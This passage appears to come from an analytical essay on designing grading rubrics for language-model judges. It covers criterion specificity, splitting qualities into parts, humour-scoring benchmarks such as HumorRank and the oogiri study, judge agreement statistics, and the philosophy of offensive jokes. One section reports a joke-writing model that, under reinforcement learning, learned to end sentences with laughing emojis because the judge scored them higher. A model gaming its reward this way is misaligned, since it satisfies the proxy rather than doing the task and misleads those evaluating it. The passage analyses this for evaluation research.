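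Another choice is between general criteria and criteria written for each prompt. In an example from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), the general criterion is that the response is correct, and the specific one is that it gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested whether judges from the Qwen family preferred a physician's reply to a bad one on questions from HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The judges were given no rubric, five broad criteria, 37 criteria shared among similar questions, or the physicians' criteria for that exact question. The question-specific criteria consistently did best. Both replies often satisfied the broad criteria, which produced ties.

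That test favoured specific criteria, because a model had written the bad replies to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, and specific criteria are well suited to catching replies that answer the wrong question. Dhole and Agichtein also call writing a rubric for every question tedious and demanding even for experts, and models do it poorly without examples. The lamp shop's anchors are a compromise between general and specific criteria. They use the general phrase "the customer's particular problem", but the grader has to identify that problem in each message.

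Worked examples can supplement descriptions, and they are most useful near the line between two levels, where a description often doesn't settle the grade. Somebody has to grade the examples first, and a judge may treat an accidental feature of them as part of the criterion. If every example of a 2 opens with "Hi", the judge may mark down an answer that opens with "Dear". In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on college chemistry answers, five graded examples raised a judge's accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 verdicts but turned 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit balances passes and failures among the examples to avoid biasing the judge towards a pass.

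A reference answer is nearly essential for grading facts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) found that judges checking for common misconceptions fell from over 90% accuracy to between 55% and 75% when the reference was removed. On another set of questions, where complete answers had several parts, cutting the reference short lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 points. For tone, a reference answer is more of a risk than a help. Sam's reply and a soberly worded one can both deserve a 2, but a judge given only the sober one as a reference may mark Sam's down for being different.

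The shop needs absolute scores because it has to know whether a reply is fit to send. With pairwise comparison, it wouldn't need scoring anchors, but it would still need a list of what counts toward the quality.

### The argument for splitting a quality into parts

The shop could replace its three-level criterion with four checks: the reply is courteous to the customer, is courteous about everyone else, mentions the particular problem, and takes charge of it. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian Portuguese chats, gives the usual reasons for splitting. Only a strong judge can reliably fold many considerations into one number, and nobody can see afterwards how it did so. A verdict on one small criterion is simpler to get. As an argument that splitting makes scores more accurate, this needs three premises:

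1. Each part is easier to judge than the whole.
2. Together, the parts cover the quality.
3. The aggregation rule combines the parts in the way that the quality does.

Splitting a subjective quality into parts may not make it easier to grade, because the parts can be as subjective as the whole. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 200 short stories for creativity and ten related qualities. On the stories written by people, the model's creativity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was slightly higher for elaboration (0.31), which is close to counting details, but only 0.01 for surprise. Novelty, effectiveness and usefulness also showed no statistically significant correlation.

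The natural reply is to split the quality only into things a grader can point to. "Mentions the particular problem" is easier to judge than "professional", but "courteous" is hardly easier. So the first premise can be true of some of the shop's checks and false of others.

Zhang provides the best evidence on coverage. Judges had to decide whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all, with omissions counting against the answer. In one condition, they had to break the answer into claims and check each one. In the other, they had to assess the answer as a whole, using a single rubric that named correctness and completeness, among other things. On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers each, the single rubric was more accurate by 7 to 16 points for all four judges. When GPT-4.1 went claim by claim, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers. Every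 claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking only those claims doesn't reveal what is missing. Likewise, a judge that checked the shop's template sentence by sentence for rudeness would find none and wouldn't notice that the shade is missing.

Splitting the reference instead of the answer fixes this. Zhang's judges beat the single rubric on ASQA by 12.5 to 21.3 points when they broke the reference into claims and checked that the answer covered each one. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Zhang for the point that splitting can hide omissions, but these results limit that point to splitting the answer. The size of the gain is partly due to the test, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the listed ones, which a check against the full list is bound to catch. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, counting correct but incomplete answers as supported, the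 ranking reversed and splitting the answer did slightly better. A rubric writer therefore has to decide whether omissions count before deciding what to split.

A list of parts can't capture qualities that depend on how the parts fit together. A reply can contain an apology, a remedy and a date and still be disjointed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tries to address this by telling the model that writes the rubric to do more than list things to mention, and to include criteria on whether the parts connect and advance the task. These criteria cover what the list misses, but judging whether the parts connect requires assessing the whole reply, which is harder than checking for each part. This trade-off is probably worst for humour, where scores can collapse when the rubric is split into separate criteria.

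The third premise fails when a good part of a reply makes up for a bad part that should have made the whole reply fail. If the shop's four checks count equally, a reply that mocks the warehouse staff still gets 0.75. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) adds that with equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same property twice. Equal weights may also not give criteria equal influence. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), when a judge gives numerical scores, the gap between satisfied and unsatisfied cases may be larger for one criterion than for another, so that criterion affects the total more.

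Rubric writers can remedy this by grouping criteria that must all hold, or by letting one fault fail the whole reply, as the shop does. They can also set each category's total weight in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, does this so that having more checks doesn't give a category more weight. Its individual criteria range in weight from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

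It is unclear how much careful weighting and structuring of criteria improves scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only the weighting and hierarchy, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement. That is a good reason not to agonise over whether a weight should be 2 or 3, but a weaker reason to let high scores on other criteria offset an insult, because a rule for rare, fatal faults barely affects average accuracy.

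A single overall verdict also combines several qualities, but nobody can see how, whereas people can at least object to an explicit formula. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, people's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, surprise and value. The model's ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration and did not correlate with surprise.

Splitting a quality into separate criteria also shows where the faults are, which is useful whether or not it makes grading more accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that marked 10.4% of missing required elements as present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an author could start by rewriting those five. Verdicts on single criteria can also help improve the outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review ten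 scientific papers with a vague one-line instruction, and the reviews scored 0.47. Another model then used the failed criteria to revise the instruction, and new reviews scored 0.85, about the same as the 0.82 achieved with an instruction prepared by experts. When a second grader scored fresh reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put splitting to a direct test. They compared five ways for a model to grade with a rubric:

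- single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score;
- list of items: the judge marks each required item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the marks are added up;
- criteria decomposition: OpenAI's o4-mini turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, with weights tuned on synthetic examples;
- metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail;
- prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

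GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku graded material that experts had already graded. The measure was the average distance between the model's score and the experts', adjusted for the length of the scale, so lower is better. The two splitting methods suit different rubrics, and each dataset had only one of them.

| Material | Splitting method | Error, single rubric | Error, split | Models that did better with the split |
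|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Decomposition | 0.119–0.136 | 0.136–0.180 | 0 of 5 |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | Decomposition | 0.098–0.146 | 0.196–0.387 | 0 of 5 |
| 48 long biology answers | List of items | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 | 3 of 5 |
| 70 logs of AI agents ordering DNA | List of items | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 | 0 of 5 |

The single rubric performed better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller models on the biology answers, where some questions had up to 22 required items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on those answers was 0.263 with the single rubric and 0.155 without it. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once, though with only 48 answers the gains could be due to chance.

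More elaborate prompts didn't help much either. Metaprompting roughly matched the single rubric on essays, but raised the error on harmful requests from about 0.1 to more than 0.43. Prompt optimisation raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 0.119 to 0.333, perhaps because it fitted the instructions too closely to the synthetic examples.

The report's headline figure is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points for the single rubric, but this is weak evidence about method because the baseline graders used the same rubric and were weaker models. The comparisons in the table are more relevant, and they are stronger evidence against these particular ways of splitting the rubric than against splitting in general. The parts came from o4-mini and the weights from 85 synthetic samples, so either could explain the poor results. The experts' grading procedure probably matters too. The essay experts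 gave each essay one holistic grade, which a single overall score imitates. The biology experts worked from lists of items, and only in biology did splitting help any of the graders. This fits Zhang's finding that the right split depends on what the labels measure.

The judges were also older models, none of them reasoning models. Even so, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric came about 3 points closer to the experts on essays than three non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

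### Autorubric's defaults

Rao and Callison-Burch chose the opposite default for Autorubric, which sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. The toolkit also asks for a short explanation of every verdict. To test some of the other settings, they changed them one at a time for three judges, which graded 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria. The figures are changes in exact agreement with the reference labels, in percentage points.

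| Default | Reason | Change tested | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of answer options | Judges may favour a position | Fixed order | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Three graded examples per criterion, if available | Show the judge where the lines fall | No examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| One judge | Cost | Several runs of the same model | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

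No single setting helped all three judges. Restoring several defaults at once to a bare configuration gained 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points. The choice of judge mattered far more, with agreement of 60.4% for Gemini, 51.0% for GPT and 19.4% for LLaMA. Each configuration ran only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that no one set of precautions suits every judge.

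When a judge answers "cannot assess", Autorubric by default leaves that criterion out of the total. This avoids a forced guess, but a reply can score higher if it gives the judge nothing to assess on its weakest point. Autorubric can instead count such criteria as failures, which is safer when a missing answer is itself a fault.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later tested the default of one call per criterion, which the earlier experiment didn't cover, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used three newer, inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts on material that people had graded, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in view. Unlike RAND's single rubric, the second method still produced a verdict on every criterion, so the test isolates the effect of separate calls.

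Accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, two favouring each method. Overall, the judges scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher when given the whole rubric, but for Luna and Gemini that lead came entirely from one set of essays by language learners. The two methods still disagreed on 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, while repeating a whole-rubric request changed 7% to 14%. An author can therefore choose the cheaper method, but shouldn't switch methods partway through a comparison.

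## Scoring humour

The humour scale for the coffee notice runs from 0 to 3, but its levels use three different criteria. Levels 0 and 1 concern whether the notice contains a joke, level 2 concerns how the joke is built, and level 3 requires a prediction of what a colleague will do after reading it. A stock joke about Mondays that the whole office repeats for a week doesn't fit any one level. It would suit any notice, which makes it a 1, but colleagues do repeat it, which meets half of the description of a 3. Rewording the anchors won't help until the author decides what "funny" should mean.

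### Five meanings of "funny"

A grader who calls a reply funny could be answering any of these questions:

| Meaning | Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Meant as a joke | Is the writer trying to be funny? | Almost any reader |
| Understood as a joke | Can the reader explain what the joke is? | A reader with the background knowledge |
| Well made | Are the idea and the wording good? | A reader with an ear for comedy |
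| Amusing to this rater | Did it amuse me? | Only that rater |
| Amusing to a stated audience | Do the people it was written for enjoy it? | Members of that audience |

Model judges are fairly good at telling whether a reply is meant as a joke. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a set topic with a punchline. They mixed deliberately serious answers in with the jokes. On a funniness scale from 0 to 4, people gave the serious answers an average of 0.98. Three model judges gave them 1.33 to 1.40, far below the 2.2 to 3.4 they gave the various groups of jokes.

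Readers can recognise a joke without understanding it. In Kim and Chilton's *HumorSkills*, 32 people rated captions for Instagram images from 1 to 5. The highest-rated caption, at 3.62, was "minecraft character looking ahh", for a picture that cropped a bearded man's head to a square. "Ahh" is slang for "ass", and characters in the video game Minecraft have cubes for heads. A rater who knows neither fact can tell that the caption is a joke without knowing what it is about.

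Kim and Chilton divide the craft of a joke into its premise (the comic idea) and its execution (everything that makes the idea work as a joke). In the coffee notice, the premise is that a broken machine is an employee who has had enough, and the execution is the personnel-office phrasing, "effective immediately". A rubric that scores craft should score the two separately, because a rewrite can fix clumsy phrasing but not the lack of a comic idea.

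A rater can admire both and still not be amused, and nobody else can correct a rater's report of what amused them. In two further studies, Kim and Chilton found that, after accounting for which system wrote the caption, differences between raters explained nearly all the remaining variation. Their statistical model gives each rater a personal baseline, so this mainly means that some people score everything higher than others do, and one rater's 3 is not directly comparable with another's.

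A model judge asked "Is it funny?" can only predict somebody's reaction, and the criterion doesn't specify whose. Naming the audience fixes that. Kim and Chilton advertised for people who identify as Gen Z and like Instagram caption humour, although more than half of the 32 participants gave no age. The office manager could write "People who use the kitchen would find this notice funny" and then ask some of them whether they do.

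### Humour theories as criteria

Many humour rubrics score a joke's structure to avoid relying on the audience's reaction, and they usually take that structure from incongruity theory. The theory, which Kim and Chilton trace to Kant, holds that people laugh when something differs from what they expected and then makes sense in a surprising way. Sakabe and colleagues use a two-stage model published by the psychologist Jerry Suls in 1972, in which a person first notices the mismatch and then resolves it by finding a rule that reconciles the punchline with the setup.

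The linguist Victor Raskin described the mismatch as a clash between two scripts, or sets of expectations about familiar situations. In his best-known example, a patient whispers to ask whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young wife whispers back that he isn't, and invites the patient in. The reader begins with a script about illness and ends with one about an affair, which explains why the wife whispers.

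The General Theory of Verbal Humor, or GTVH, extends this account to six components. The table applies them to a pun, a deadpan line and an anti-joke, which sets up a punchline and withholds it.

| Component | Pun: "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus." | Deadpan: "The lift is out of order. The stairs are where we left them." | Anti-joke: "Why did the photographer retire? He had reached retirement age." |
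|---|---|---|---|
| Script opposition: the clash | Cameras and ageing minds | A helpful notice and a useless one | A riddle and a plain question |
| Logical mechanism: what links the scripts | One word with two senses | Treating the obvious as news | Answering the riddle literally |
| Situation | A photographer's old age | A broken lift | A photographer's retirement |
| Target | Old photographers | Official notices | Whoever expected a pun |
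| Narrative strategy: the form | A twist on a saying | An announcement | Question and answer |
| Language: the wording | Needs "focus" | Needs to be flat and short | Needs no particular words |

Linguists designed the theory to describe jokes, and it describes all three lines. It is nearly useless as a checklist, because all three fill every cell and would get full marks, as would many bad jokes. "When photographers become elderly they do not die, but their focus deteriorates" keeps the clash, the double meaning, the situation and the target, but is barely a joke any more.

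Incongruity and resolution make stricter checks. A rubric could require that the text set up an expectation, that the ending break it, and that something in the text then make sense of the ending. The pun passes all three checks because "focus" has a second meaning. A literal judge would probably fail the deadpan line on the last check, because no word in it has a second meaning and the reader has to remember other notices that solemnly state the obvious.

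The anti-joke is worse, because its answer is what a sensible person would expect. It breaks an expectation only for a reader who was expecting a pun. A judge that counts this as a broken expectation must also pass every riddle whose punchline falls flat, since those disappoint the reader in the same way. A rubric author who wants to reward deadpan humour and anti-jokes therefore needs to include examples of them, or a criterion about the audience.

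*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a leaderboard of models that write jokes, turns the GTVH into labels for a judge to apply, such as "incongruity", "wordplay" and "conciseness". The labels fit the theory loosely. For example, wordplay is filed under logical mechanism in one place and under language in another. The judge gives these labels only to the winner of each comparison and gives the loser labels for faults, such as "cliché".

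The labels are hard to use as evidence about what makes jokes funny because the judge recorded them only for winning jokes. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a companion project that trained a small model to write jokes, reports that the judge labelled 85% of winners with "incongruity" and 96% with "punchline positioning". These figures don't show whether the losing jokes had less incongruity. The judge also returns its verdict and labels in one response, so the labels may be justifications made to fit the verdict, not the reasons for it.

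### Irrelevant answers in the oogiri study

A judge that gives credit for a broken expectation without checking for a resolution should like answers that have nothing to do with the question. Sakabe and colleagues tested nearly this. For each of 200 oogiri topics they gathered a popular, a middling and an unpopular human answer, a joke from each of three models, a serious answer, and an "unrelated" answer, which was the top-voted joke for some other topic. Four people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness, and so did three model judges. These are the averages for funniness:

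| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Middling | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Unpopular | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Unrelated | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People found the unrelated answers even less funny than the serious ones, but Gemini rated them above genuine jokes that were unpopular. A separate relevance criterion would not have caught the problem, because Gemini gave the unrelated answers 3.20 for relevance and the other two judges gave them about 2.5, while people gave them 0.94. Across all answers, the rank correlation between human and model scores for funniness was only 0.17 to 0.27.

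Sakabe and colleagues explain this with Suls's two stages. Funniness was most closely tied to empathy (how easily a rater could relate to the answer) in the human ratings, and to novelty in the models' ratings. On this reading, the models' scores reflect the surprise but not the shared experience that resolves it. Sakabe and colleagues also suggest that models trained to be agreeable are less likely to give low marks.

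Both explanations are plausible, but the unrelated answers may also have had an advantage. Each had won a vote elsewhere, so its wording was already good, and a model that knows many associations may be able to invent a link that no human reader would see. The rubric was little help to the judges, because its only anchors for funniness were 0 for not funny at all, 2 for somewhat funny and 4 for very funny.

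### HumorRank's failed scales

When Ajayi and Mitra built HumorRank, they wanted a judge to score many jokes about the same news headline. They tried three absolute scales and gave up on all of them.

| Scale | Scores collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 0 to 100 | 17,317 | Most scores fell in a high band, with an average spread of 20.6 points within a headline |
| Four scores from 1 to 5, converted to 0–100 | About 12,000 | 88.5% of totals were exactly 70.0, and on 30.8% of headlines every joke tied |
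| One score from 1 to 20 | About 12,000 | 82.7% of scores were between 13 and 16, and on 22.2% of headlines the spread was a point or less |

In the second attempt, Ajayi and Mitra had the judge score incongruity, resolution, language and punchline separately, hoping this would force it to distinguish between jokes. Instead it gave nearly every joke the same pattern, such as 4, 4, 3 and 4. If a 1 counts as 0 and a 5 as 100, those scores become 75, 75, 50 and 75, and the total is 70 when language has a fifth of the weight. If a judge gives every joke the same pattern, four criteria produce ties as reliably as one. The third attempt added the persona of a seasoned comedy judge and did little better.

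The first scale didn't collapse so clearly. For a headline about whether body wipes work, the judge gave fifteen jokes only six different scores, from 62 to 87. Ajayi and Mitra object that two rambling jokes shared the top score while two tighter ones that played on experts who "weigh in" got 62. But those are their own opinions of the jokes, and plenty of readers would also rank a pun about scales last.

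They conclude that absolute scoring can't produce a leaderboard from this kind of material "regardless of rubric quality". Three differently built scales failed in much the same way across about 41,000 scores. A stronger judge might also bunch its scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study.

But the experiments don't support such a general claim. Ajayi and Mitra name the judge only for the first scale, where they used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. They also ran a pilot with Gemini on 120 headlines but don't report the results, which might have shown whether another judge did better. The anchors they quote from the 0–100 rubric are bare labels such as "excellent" and "good", and they don't report trying graded example jokes, the obvious next step. People didn't score the same jokes on the same scales, so it is unclear how far apart the scores should have been, and fifteen mediocre jokes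 about body wipes may all deserve a 14.

Bunched scores can still rank models. A leaderboard compares each model's average score over hundreds of headlines, and those averages may differ slightly even if most individual jokes tie. Ajayi and Mitra measured the bunching but didn't report whether the averages ranked the models differently from the method they adopted later.

The oogiri ratings are the best evidence that the scale isn't the problem. Human raters saw only one kind of answer for each topic, so they couldn't compare a popular joke with an unpopular one. They still separated each of the three tiers from the next by more than 0.6 points. The model judges used the same scale and hardly separated the tiers.

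Model judges can also do better on an absolute scale when it measures something other than amusement. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), expert annotators and two model judges rated jokes from 1 to 5 for "humor acceptance" and social sensitivity. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.60 and 0.85. This is consistent with the finding that judges struggle to score funniness, because acceptance depends partly on who is joking about whom, which a model can identify from the text. But it counts against a rule that absolute scales fail for anything to do with humour.

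### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry formula

HumorRank replaces the scales with a tournament. Nine models each write a joke for the same prompt, and a judge compares every pair, for 36 comparisons per prompt. The 300 headlines produce 10,800 verdicts, and a second, more varied set of 400 prompts adds 14,400. For each pair, the judge gives a brief reason, chooses A, B or a tie, and adds the GTVH labels. Ajayi and Mitra swap the order of the jokes across comparisons so that a preference for the first position cancels out.

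An early prompt for this method required long reasoning before the verdict, and the judge declared a tie in about 62% of cases. The final prompt instructs the judge to trust its first impression and to call a tie only when the jokes are truly equal. Relying on first impressions probably suits humour, since people don't usually decide a joke is funny by reasoning about it, but the prompt partly determines how many ties occur.

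To turn wins into a ranking, HumorRank uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a single rating, R. The difference between two ratings determines how often one should beat the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. On the headlines, GPT-5 was rated 1307.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 was rated 1156.9. With that 150.6-point difference, GPT-5 should win about 70% of their duels. A program finds the ratings that make all the recorded results most probable, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than a win over a weak one.

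The formula assumes that a single number can describe how funny a model is. It would fit badly if the models beat one another in a cycle, for example if one model's puns regularly beat a second model's satire, the satire beat a third model's absurdity, and the absurdity beat the puns. Ajayi and Mitra looked for such cycles among the nine models and found none. Because the ratings are based on pairwise verdicts, they show only how funny the models are relative to one another.

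### Agreement between judges

Ajayi and Mitra used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the final judges. Both date from 2024, before several of the models whose jokes they graded, including GPT-5. Ajayi and Mitra had also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on five headlines, but rejected them because each chose its own jokes 87.5% of the time.

This is weak evidence that GPT-5 is biased towards its own jokes. They appeared in 40 duels on those headlines, and GPT-5 chose them 35 times. Llama, a neutral judge, chose GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time in the full tournament, which would be about 34 out of 40. HumorRank may therefore have rejected a capable judge that was right to rate its own jokes the best. The evidence of bias is stronger for Gemini, because Llama chose its jokes only 63% of the time.

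The two judges, Llama and Qwen, ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. On both sets of prompts, they agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.889. They agreed less often about individual jokes, on 82.9% of verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts smooths out those differences, so a ranking of models can be stable even when the verdict on any one joke is doubtful.

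To compare the judges with people, Ajayi and Mitra asked three master's students to choose the funnier joke in each of 90 pairs, selected so that both jokes were reasonably good. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416 among the students alone and 0.432 when Llama's choices were included. Llama seems to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

How well that is depends on what alpha means here. Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, and alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs in the whole set. If nine names occur equally often, it expects two raters to agree by chance one time in nine and to disagree the other eight. But each pair contains only two jokes, so two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Their alpha would be:

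alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − (1/2) / (8/9) ≈ 0.44

The students' 0.416 is slightly below the coin-tossers' figure. That figure would be lower if some models won more often than others, as they surely did, so the students may have shared some taste. But 0.416 is not evidence of moderate agreement about what is funny, and it is an easy figure for a judge to match.

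The human check in HumorGen points to the same conclusion. Three students judged 60 pairs and were unanimous on 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected on average from random voting. Llama agreed with the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%) and with individual votes 52.4% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra describe the 58.3% as well above chance, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. Most of the pairs consisted of two decent jokes, so the result is weak evidence that Llama can choose between good jokes and doesn't settle whether it can tell a good joke from a dreadful one.

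That choice mattered in HumorGen because Llama's ranking determined which jokes were used to train the small model. Two larger models generated 24 jokes for each of 1,200 headlines, in the voices of six comic characters, and the top ten for each headline went into the training set. Llama ranked the anxious "Neurotic" highest and the punning "Wordsmith" lowest. Wordsmith jokes were a sixth of those generated but only 9% of the training set, while Neurotic jokes made up 24%. No one on the project decided that the model should learn fewer puns.

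Newer judges also agree with one another more than with people. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) each played 4,947 rounds twice, with the cards in a different order each time. They chose the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, where random choice would match 10% of the time. Any two models chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds.

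Always picking the most popular card matched the players' choices in 19% of rounds, more often than any of the five models did. Some of the preferences the models share have little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last, and all five models chose jokes about bodies more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly. For three of the models, Fettach and colleagues could predict more than a third of the choices from the cards' topics and positions, without the sentence the cards were meant to complete.

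Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would have made the same one. If two players would agree 25% of the time, the models are doing quite well. The models' agreement with one another is still evidence only of reliability, as is HumorRank's 0.889.

### Proxies for humour in training

Training demands more of a humour rubric than ranking does. A developer who trained Kimi K2 to write jokes replaced "funny" with properties that a judge could check. The developer was responding to an interviewer who had presented comedy as a quality that no reward could capture, and who had asked which of two people is wrong when they disagree about a joke.

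The model first trained on 48,000 examples of posts, videos and humour writing, which gave it a suitable voice. Reinforcement learning then used seven criteria, including whether the reply used specific names rather than general terms and whether it kept to a single premise and built on it. A smaller model from the Qwen family scored each reply on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores.

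After a few hundred steps, the joke writer was ending every sentence with laughing emojis. The emojis had nothing to do with the jokes, but the judge gave higher scores to replies that contained them. The developer added an eighth criterion, which gave an automatic zero to any reply with laugh signals, hedging, comments on itself or phrases typical of AI writing.

The seven criteria were proxies, properties that often accompany good jokes without making anything funny. A line from an expense report, such as "Our Leeds office spent £4,312 on printer ink in March", is specific and commits fully to its premise, but it isn't funny. The emojis were another proxy, though nobody had chosen them. People put laughing faces next to things they find funny, so a judge trained on a lot of human writing may well associate the two. That association stopped being reliable once a model learned to add the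 faces itself.

The same problem arose again when the developer tried to use TikTok comments as training data, measuring how funny each comment was by its number of likes. Some of the most-liked comments were just a row of laughing faces. The developer also had a small OpenAI model write funny and unfunny versions of the same text. The "funny" versions were long and manic, and the "unfunny" ones were often closer to good deadpan.

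The eighth criterion dealt with the symptom the developer had noticed, but it doesn't help predict which signal the model will find next. Its automatic zero also removes some legitimate jokes along with the emojis. "I'm not saying the meeting was long, but I have a beard now" depends on a hedge, and an anti-joke may need to comment on itself. The developer considered the finished model a success and published some of its jokes, but without audience ratings it is hard to tell which of the eight criteria helped.

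A proxy can work well when it stands for something narrower than funniness. *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) tested whether French translations of English puns still contained a pun. Model judges reported wordplay too often. On one set of translations, people found it in 44%, while GPT-5.1 found it in 64% and a small Qwen model in 94%. The pun in the English may have led the judges to report one in the French even when it was missing.

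Ermakova and colleagues got better results from a much cruder test. They collected good human translations of each pun, marked the words that carried the double meaning, and checked whether a new translation contained any of them. For the line about old photographers, the list includes "objectif", which means both "lens" and "goal". On each of two sets of translations, the share that passed had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share that people judged successful.

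Those correlations come from ranking whole batches of translations, and most of the batches in one set were artificial mixtures of good and literal ones. The test also misses a new pun that none of the human translators thought of. Above all, nobody had trained a translation model to pass it. A model rewarded for every "objectif" would soon use the word in every sentence about a photographer, whether or not there was a joke.

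## Telling funny from offensive

A notice saying that the coffee machine resigned "citing burnout, like Dave in Accounts" might get the biggest laugh in the kitchen, but it would upset Dave. A rubric can include separate scores for humour and offence, but its author still has to decide whether unkindness should lower the humour score and what to do with a notice that scores high on both. Those decisions depend on whether offence makes a joke less funny, has no effect, or sometimes makes it funnier.

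### Four views of offence and humour

Philosophers have defended all three answers and a mixture of them. *In Defense of Comic Pluralism* (Sharadin, 2017) sorts the views by how a moral flaw affects a joke. Each view has a different consequence for a rubric.

| View | Effect of a moral flaw on funniness | Consequence for a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Moralism | Lowers it | The humour score already reflects the offence, so a separate deduction counts it twice |
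| Amoralism | None | Humour and offence need separate scores |
| Immoralism | Raises it | The scores should be separate, and a deduction takes back points that the offence earned |
| Pluralism | Lowers it in some jokes, raises it in others | No fixed adjustment to the humour score is right for every joke |

Arguments about moral flaws in jokes also apply fairly well to offence, although people can take offence at a harmless joke. Sharadin sets out an argument for moralism by the philosopher Aaron Smuts, who says that people who condemn a joke usually feel disgust or anger, and that those feelings suppress amusement. Hardly anyone could laugh at a joke about Jews told by Hitler at a Nuremberg rally. Smuts challenges immoralists to describe a comparable process by which a flaw could make a joke funnier. Sharadin answers that amusement sometimes comes first. A listener who laughs and then disapproves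 has two clashing attitudes to the same joke, and the clash can itself be funny.

Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, defends a milder moralism, in which a bad attitude counts against a joke's humour but clever wordplay may still make it funny. He says the attitude belongs to a particular telling of the joke, because Jews who joke about themselves may use the same stereotypes as a racist but express something quite different. A judge that sees only the words can't tell which attitude the joke expresses, so the rubric should state who is speaking and to whom.

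The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson accept that moral judgment can increase or reduce amusement but, as Sharadin notes, they call it a fallacy to let it do so. Their position suggests telling raters that "it would be wrong to laugh at this" is a reason for a high offence score, not for a low humour score, though raters may not be able to follow that instruction.

### Benign violation theory

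A psychological theory explains why each side has good examples. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people find something funny when three conditions hold:

1. they see it as a violation, something that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be;
2. they see it as benign, or acceptable;
3. they see it in both ways at once.

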